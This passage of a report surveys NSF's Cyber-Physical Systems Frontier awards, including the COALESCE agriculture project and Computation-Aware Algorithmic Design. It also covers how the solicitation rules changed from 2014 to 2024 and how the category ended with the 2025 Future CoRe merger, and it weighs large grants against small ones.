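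Such a model could reveal faults that no single controller would detect, such as a problem at one station that makes parts arrive late three stations later. It could also show how to reroute work. Suppose three identical machines can each process 40 parts an hour and are each processing 30. If one breaks down, a controller that monitors all three can raise the other two to 40 each, so that the factory produces 80 parts an hour, compared with 60 without rerouting. The disadvantage is that a central system with access to every machine needs strong protection against errors and intruders.

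### COALESCE: treating plants one at a time

COALESCE (COntext Aware LEarning for Sustainable CybEr-agricultural systems) applied the same idea of detailed monitoring to farms. Soumik Sarkar of Iowa State University led it with Girish Chowdhary of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. It is the largest known Frontier award after FORCES. Iowa State University's *$7 million Cyber-Physical Systems Frontier award* names the Department of Agriculture's research institute as joint funder with NSF, and CPS-VO's *COALESCE* reports that the institute paid for the Illinois part. The Center for Digital Agriculture (2021) reported that Iowa's soybean growers' association and researchers from George Mason, Ohio State and the University of Arizona also took part.

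Farmers usually spray a whole field even when only some plants need treatment. If disease affects 5 plants in 100, about 95% of the chemical goes to healthy ones. The COALESCE team wanted drones and small ground robots to examine plants individually. The ground robots would also fertilize, weed around or remove plants one at a time. Iowa State University (2021) described the goal as ending farmers' reliance on heavy machinery and blanket spraying. Lighter machines would also compact the soil less and might suit small farms that can't afford large equipment.

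Treating plants individually requires a prediction for each one, and a single plant provides little data. Sarkar and Chowdhary (2024), in *COALESCE*, proposed building knowledge of plant biophysics into the machine-learning model so that it would not have to learn everything about growth from measurements. The team tested its equipment in soybean plots at Iowa State and planned to use an experimental farm at Illinois.

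### Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design: when the answer comes late

The most recent known Frontier award funds *Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project on computing limits, which affect every computer-controlled machine. Ricardo Sanfelice of UC Santa Cruz leads it, with investigators at Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania, Vanderbilt and the University of Colorado Boulder. One of the original Santa Cruz investigators has since moved to Iowa State.

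UC Santa Cruz's *~$6M NSF grant for cyber-physical systems project* puts the award at "nearly $6 million", and CU Boulder gives both $5.8 million and $6 million, which are probably all versions of the same sum. HigherGov's *Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a copy of the federal grant record, shows that NSF had committed $4.97 million to Santa Cruz by September 2024, up from $2.12 million at the start. The rest of the roughly $6 million may be later instalments or a linked grant to another university.

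A machine keeps moving while its controller calculates the next command, so the command is always based on slightly old information. Suppose a car's controller can take measurements and change its commands every 0.1 seconds, but needs 0.25 seconds for each calculation. A command based on the measurement at time zero takes effect at 0.3 seconds. The controller then starts its next calculation, which takes effect at 0.6 seconds. Just before then, the car is still using a command based on data 0.6 seconds old. If it is closing on the car ahead at 5 meters per second, the gap has shrunk by 3 meters since the measurement.

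Delays of this sort could undermine the guarantees from earlier Frontier projects. The barrier-function controllers from Correct-by-Design, for example, have to solve an optimization problem many times a second. The delay also varies, because some calculations take more steps than others and programs on the same processor compete for memory. Engineers can allow for the longest possible delay, but they may then buy a much more powerful computer than the machine usually needs.

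### Simulating the car and the chip together

In *Sharc*, Wintz, Sonmez and colleagues (2025) presented a simulator that shows how such delays affect a machine. It combines a simulation of the machine's physics with Scarab, an existing program that simulates a processor one clock cycle at a time. At each control step, Scarab calculates how long the controller's code would take to run on a chosen processor. The physics simulation keeps the previous command in force for that long, then switches to the new one.

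Engineers can therefore change a processor's cache size or clock speed and see whether a car still keeps a safe distance. They can also test processors that no one has built, which would be impossible with a real chip. Wintz and colleagues suggest that a carmaker could use the simulator to check whether new software would run safely on last year's models. They demonstrated the simulator on adaptive cruise control and on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. Both used model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly predicts the machine's behavior over a short period and chooses the best sequence of commands. This method handles complicated goals well but needs a lot of computation.

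Simulating every clock cycle is slow, so the team found a way to simulate many control steps at once. Sanfelice, Arcak and colleagues (2024) explained in *Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the program restarts from the first step at which a calculation overran its time limit. This saves the most time when overruns are rare.

### Predicting delays without measuring them all

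Two of the project's investigators, Linh Thi Xuan Phan and Abhishek Halder, have worked on predicting how a program will behave when it shares a processor. A program's speed depends on how much cache and memory bandwidth it receives and on the processor's frequency. Twenty settings for cache, 20 for bandwidth and 10 for frequency make 4,000 combinations, and engineers would have to run the program many times under each.

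Bondar, Gifford and colleagues (2023), in *Path Structured Multimarginal Schrödinger Bridge for Probabilistic Learning*, first dealt with a single combination. They ran a controller repeatedly and recorded its use of the hardware at a few moments. The measurements from each moment form a cloud of points, one for each run. They then used a mathematical tool called a Schrödinger bridge to find the most likely way for one cloud to turn into the next, which is roughly the way that requires the least change while matching every measured cloud. The result predicts the controller's hardware use between measurements.

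*Generative Profiling for Soft Real-Time Systems and its Applications to Resource Allocation* (Bondar, Eisenklam and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to combinations of hardware settings that no one has measured. The researchers added the settings to each data point, so that the clouds also show how settings and behavior are related. After calculating the bridge, they used Bayes' rule to get the prediction for any particular setting. For instance, measurements with 10% and 80% of the cache and bandwidth can yield a prediction for 20% of the cache and 50% of the bandwidth. The researchers tested their predictions on standard benchmark programs and built a prototype that reallocates a processor's resources as programs run. An earlier form of the technique appears in *CORD* (2025), which combines dividing resources with setting deadlines.

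The method finds the most likely behavior rather than the slowest possible behavior. That suits "soft" real-time systems, which can tolerate an occasional missed deadline, but it would not by itself justify a guarantee that a car's brakes will always respond in time. The 2026 study also covered only programs that follow the same sequence of instructions on every run. Many controllers don't, because their next step depends on what the sensors detect.

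The project has also put controllers on real roads. Sanfelice and colleagues list a 2022 test of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle in live multi-lane traffic, which took the method behind Correct-by-Design's cruise control from scale-model cars to real traffic. In a Vanderbilt course, nine student teams each had 15 weeks to develop a demonstration. All nine demonstrations ran on the open road, with a safety controller that made it possible to try the students' new designs there.

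### Which awards are still running

Of the six projects, only Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design has yet to reach its scheduled end, in June 2027. HigherGov lists it as ongoing, but that record dates from September 2024. UC Santa Cruz's project page gives better evidence of recent activity, listing a workshop in Saint-Malo, France, for May 2026. COALESCE's grant was due to end on 31 March 2026, and the Cognitive Autonomy team expected to finish in 2025. There is no public sign that NSF terminated any of the three early, though the available records are too old or too brief to rule it out.

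No Frontier award is known to have begun after 2022. The awards that CPS-VO lists as starting between June and September 2025 include Small and Medium projects and grants for early-career researchers, but no Frontier projects. The last NSF call to include the category, *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), offered up to $7 million for a Frontier project. The government's grants website archived it in July 2025.

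## Later rules and the end of the category, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 to 2024, NSF kept the ceiling for Frontier projects at $7 million but cut the expected number of awards per call from about two to about one. In July 2025 it closed the category, and the most any project could request from the CPS program fell to $1 million.

### Ten years of small changes

| Solicitation | Frontier request | Frontier awards expected | Program budget expected | Frontier submission dates |
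|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 14-542 | $1 million to $7 million | 2 | $35 million | May to June and December 2014 |
| NSF 15-541 | $1 million to $7 million | 2 | $34 million | April to May 2015 |
| NSF 16-549 | $1 million to $7 million | 2 | $34 million | May to June 2016 |
| NSF 17-529 | $1 million to $7 million | 2 | $31.5 million | February to March 2017 |
| NSF 18-538 | $1 million to $7 million | 2 | $29.5 million | April to May 2018 |
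| NSF 19-553 | $1.2 million to $7 million | no separate figure | $51.5 million | September 2019 |
| NSF 20-563 | $1.2 million to $7 million | no separate figure | $17 million | December 2020 |
| NSF 21-551 | $1.2 million to $7 million | 1 | $32.4 million | June 2023 |
| NSF 24-581 | $1.2 million to $7 million | 1 | $30.07 million | August to September 2024 |

In 2017, NSF replaced the Breakthrough and Synergy classes with Small and Medium. In 2019, it raised the limit for Medium, the class below Frontier, from $1 million to $1.2 million, and also raised the minimum Frontier request.

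Under the 2014 call, NSF let a Frontier team request up to $1 million above the $7 million ceiling to develop its results into something that companies or public bodies could use. The team had to release any software from this extra work under an open-source license. NSF dropped the option in 2024 and told teams to apply for a supplement instead, once their projects had made significant progress. No known award from these years exceeded $7 million.

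NSF made fewer Frontier awards than it had expected. Its five calls from 2014 to 2018 allowed for about ten, if enough good proposals arrived. Only seven known projects began between 2014 and 2019, and one, ROSELINE, may have been proposed under the 2013 rules. None is known to have begun in 2017 or 2018.

Until 2018, Frontier teams applied at the same time as everyone else. NSF first gave them separate dates in 2019, just after a government shutdown. That year, Small and Medium teams had 60 days to prepare their proposals, instead of the usual minimum of 90, and had to submit them by 12 April. Frontier teams had until 26 September. The following year, NSF announced that it expected to accept Small and Medium proposals at any time from fiscal 2021, but kept fixed dates for Frontier proposals. Fixed dates let reviewers compare all the candidates at once, which is useful when an agency expects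 to fund only one project.

NSF also changed its review process. The 2013 call, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation*, had offered only reviews by individual experts and panels. In 2014, NSF added reverse site review, in which a team presents its plan to the reviewers and answers their questions instead of hosting them for a visit. It also committed to convening several panels, grouped by topic. Reverse site review seems best suited to Frontier projects, since reviewers can question a large team about how the parts of its plan fit together. But NSF listed it as an option for the whole program and did not say when it would use it.

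### The 2024 rules

NSF 24-581 was the last call to include Frontier projects. The main requirement was still that a Frontier project do work that a set of smaller projects could not. Since 2018, NSF had also wanted Frontier projects to "push the boundaries of CPS well beyond today's systems and capabilities".

In 2014, a Frontier team had 20 pages to describe its project, plus up to two for a collaboration plan and three for an education plan. By 2024, the limit was still 20 pages, five more than other applicants had, but it included both plans. A team that wrote them at their old maximum length had only 15 pages left for everything else. NSF also required a chart of the main tasks and how they depended on one another, and it returned proposals unread if they lacked certain labeled sections.

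NSF expected to follow the winning project closely. The principal investigator, who is responsible for the grant, and all co-investigators had to attend a kick-off meeting in person. The team then had to meet NSF at least once a year to report progress, preferably with all the investigators there in person. Like every other project in the program, the project also had to send a representative to a two-day annual meeting, with a poster and a short video. A Frontier project also needed concrete plans to share results, testbeds or other products, beyond sharing the poster and video on the CPS Virtual Organization's website.

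The most significant new requirement was a plan of one to three pages for broadening participation in computing, meaning work to bring in groups underrepresented in the field. In 2014, NSF had expressed interest in ideas for doing this, and in 2018 it began to require practical measures from Frontier teams. By 2024, NSF was returning Frontier proposals unread if they lacked a plan. Reviewers had to judge whether the plan was soundly reasoned and could have a measurable effect, how the team would assess its success, and whether the team had the resources and skills to carry it out. Medium projects needed an approved plan only by the time of the award, and Small projects did not need one.

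NSF also narrowed the range of projects that could compete. Several other federal agencies helped fund the program but did not usually consider Frontier projects, so a Frontier proposal had to serve NSF's own research aims, particularly those of its computing directorate. The Department of Agriculture's research institute would consider a Frontier project on a critical farming problem, but only at the lower end of the budget range. Under that rule, a project as large as COALESCE, which the institute had helped fund in 2021, would probably have needed most of its money from NSF.

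By 2024, medical projects could compete only in the Small class. NSF directed teams with Medium-sized medical proposals to its Smart Health program but named no alternative for larger ones. CyberHeart, the 2015 project on heart devices, could not have applied as a Frontier project under these rules. The National Institutes of Health, a partner since 2015, had also left the program by then.

### Could NSF afford a full-size award?

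NSF expected to make about 15 Small awards, 15 Medium awards and one Frontier award under the 2024 call. At their ceilings, these would have cost:

15 × $0.6 million + 15 × $1.2 million + $7 million = $34 million

NSF expected to have $30.07 million, so it would have been $3.93 million short. To pay for a full-size Frontier project, it would have had to give up four Medium projects or seven Small ones. The same calculation for the 2021 call gives $32.5 million, almost exactly the $32.4 million NSF expected to have. The shortfall grew mainly because the program's budget shrank by $2.33 million. The rest of the increase came from NSF raising the limit for Small awards from $500,000 to $600,000 in 2024, which added $1.5 million to the cost of 15 awards.

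There may have been no shortfall, because the Department of Agriculture's institute expected to contribute $4 million in fiscal 2024 and NSF did not specify whether its own figure included that money. If it did not, the total was $34.07 million, enough to fund every award at its ceiling. Paying for the Frontier project in five equal yearly instalments would also have cut the first-year cost of all the awards to $28.4 million, though NSF might have owed instalments on earlier awards.

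### The last Frontier proposals

The final submission window for Frontier proposals ran from 14 August to 3 September 2024. NSF aimed to decide on proposals within six months, in this case by early March 2025, but warned that large or complex ones could take longer. Fiscal 2024 ended on 30 September, so any award would probably have depended on the fiscal 2025 budget.

No known Frontier award came from that window. NSF may have declined every proposal, or it may have made an award too late to appear on CPS-VO's list of projects that started in mid-2025. The previous window, in June 2023, also led to no known award, so the category may in practice have ended with Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design in 2022.

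In the 2024 call, NSF described the Frontier window as annual but gave no dates after 2024. It replaced the call before a second window opened.

### The 2025 merger

On 25 July 2025, NSF replaced the program's call with *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (NSF 25-543), a general call for computing research that covers eleven programs, from the theory of algorithms to computing education. NSF also merged the CPS program with Smart and Connected Communities, which had combined social and technical research on local problems such as transportation and disaster response.

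The merged program has two tracks. Proposals to the foundational track must advance the general science of cyber-physical systems. Proposals to the community-inspired track must start from the needs of a clearly defined community, which need not be geographical, and involve its members in shaping the research.

NSF dropped the size classes. A project in any of the eleven programs may now request up to $1 million over up to four years. NSF expects most projects to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, and it discourages requests for more than $300,000 in any one year. A $7 million Frontier project spread over five years would have cost $1.4 million a year, nearly five times that $300,000. The smallest Frontier project and the largest Medium ones would also exceed the new $1 million limit.

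NSF also removed most of the special requirements. It no longer asks for a collaboration plan or a plan for broadening participation, and reviewers apply only the two criteria used across the agency. Frontier and Medium teams previously had to include experiments on an actual cyber-physical system. NSF now "strongly" encourages but does not require researchers on the foundational track to validate their work with prototypes or tests, according to the merged program's page, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*.

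NSF explained the merger but not the end of large grants. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, a presentation for applicants by Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, says the two programs were merging "to show the maturing of the area" and to set out the two tracks. In its 2017 call, NSF had written that "we do not yet have a mature science" for engineering highly dependable cyber-physical systems.

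The Frontier category seems to have ended because NSF moved the program into a call with one set of rules for all eleven programs. The $1 million cap applies to all of them, so it was probably not a judgment on Frontier projects in particular. Greater maturity would not necessarily make large projects less useful, since an established field may have more results ready for a large team to combine, while a young one may benefit more from many small experiments.

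A team whose Frontier proposal had failed could apply again, and NSF did not count the earlier proposal toward its limit of two per person in any 12 months. But the team would have had to cut its budget by at least a sixth, and by 86% if it had asked for the maximum.

NSF 25-543 still appears to be in force. In August 2026, NSF named it as the latest version on its archived page for the 2021 call. NSF accepts proposals at any time but sets target dates each September and February. The first target date in 2027 is 4 February.

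### A few large grants or many small ones?

The CPS program made 1,424 awards worth about $856 million from 2009 to 2025, according to Dubey and colleagues, an average of about $600,000 each. The eleven known Frontier projects cost about $57 million, equivalent to roughly 7% of the program's spending. That total includes the Department of Agriculture's share of COALESCE. Frontier projects averaged $5.2 million each, almost nine times the average award. The difference between Frontier projects and other projects is probably smaller, because one project often consists of several linked awards.

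The argument for large grants is that some problems have parts that can't be solved separately. In VeHICaL, for example, the controller, the alert and the driver's response affected one another. Separate teams could study them, but each would have to guess what the others would produce. A large project can also keep specialists together for five years and pay for a shared testbed.

The new limit makes such teams hard to support. Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design, for example, involved researchers at five universities. If they shared $1 million equally over four years, each university would receive $50,000 a year, probably too little to employ one full-time researcher. Several groups could submit separate proposals for parts of the same problem, but reviewers might approve only some of them, leaving gaps in the plan.

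However, large grants concentrate risk. For $6.6 million, NSF could have funded eleven Small projects at the 2024 ceiling instead of one large Frontier project. If each had a 20% chance of producing an important result, NSF could expect about two such results and would have a 91% chance of getting at least one. A Frontier project with a 50% chance of success would have to produce a result more than four times as valuable as a Small project's to be the better investment. Small grants also support more research groups and more ideas, and they spare applicants the work of preparing an elaborate proposal when NSF expects to fund only one.

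This comparison assumes that small projects could eventually produce the same kind of results. NSF's rules for Frontier projects were based on the opposite assumption, so the comparison's validity depends largely on whether a team's problem needed a single large project. Even in 2024, NSF gave reviewers no separate criterion for judging that.

The projects' own records don't show whether Frontier grants achieved more than smaller grants would have. NSF requires every team to write a public report on its outcomes but posts it exactly as submitted, so it is not an independent assessment. Counting publications or software tools would not be a fair test either, because strong researchers, chosen in a demanding competition, might have done equally well with smaller grants. A better test would compare each Frontier project with a set of smaller projects that had similar researchers, worked on the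 same problem and cost the same in total.

The 2025 change may have had little effect on the typical grant. NSF expects to make 400 to 600 awards a year with $280 million across the eleven programs, or an average of $467,000 to $700,000 each. The CPS program's historical average of about $600,000 falls within that range. The change mainly hurts teams whose projects need more than $1 million, because the program no longer has a separate class of award for them.
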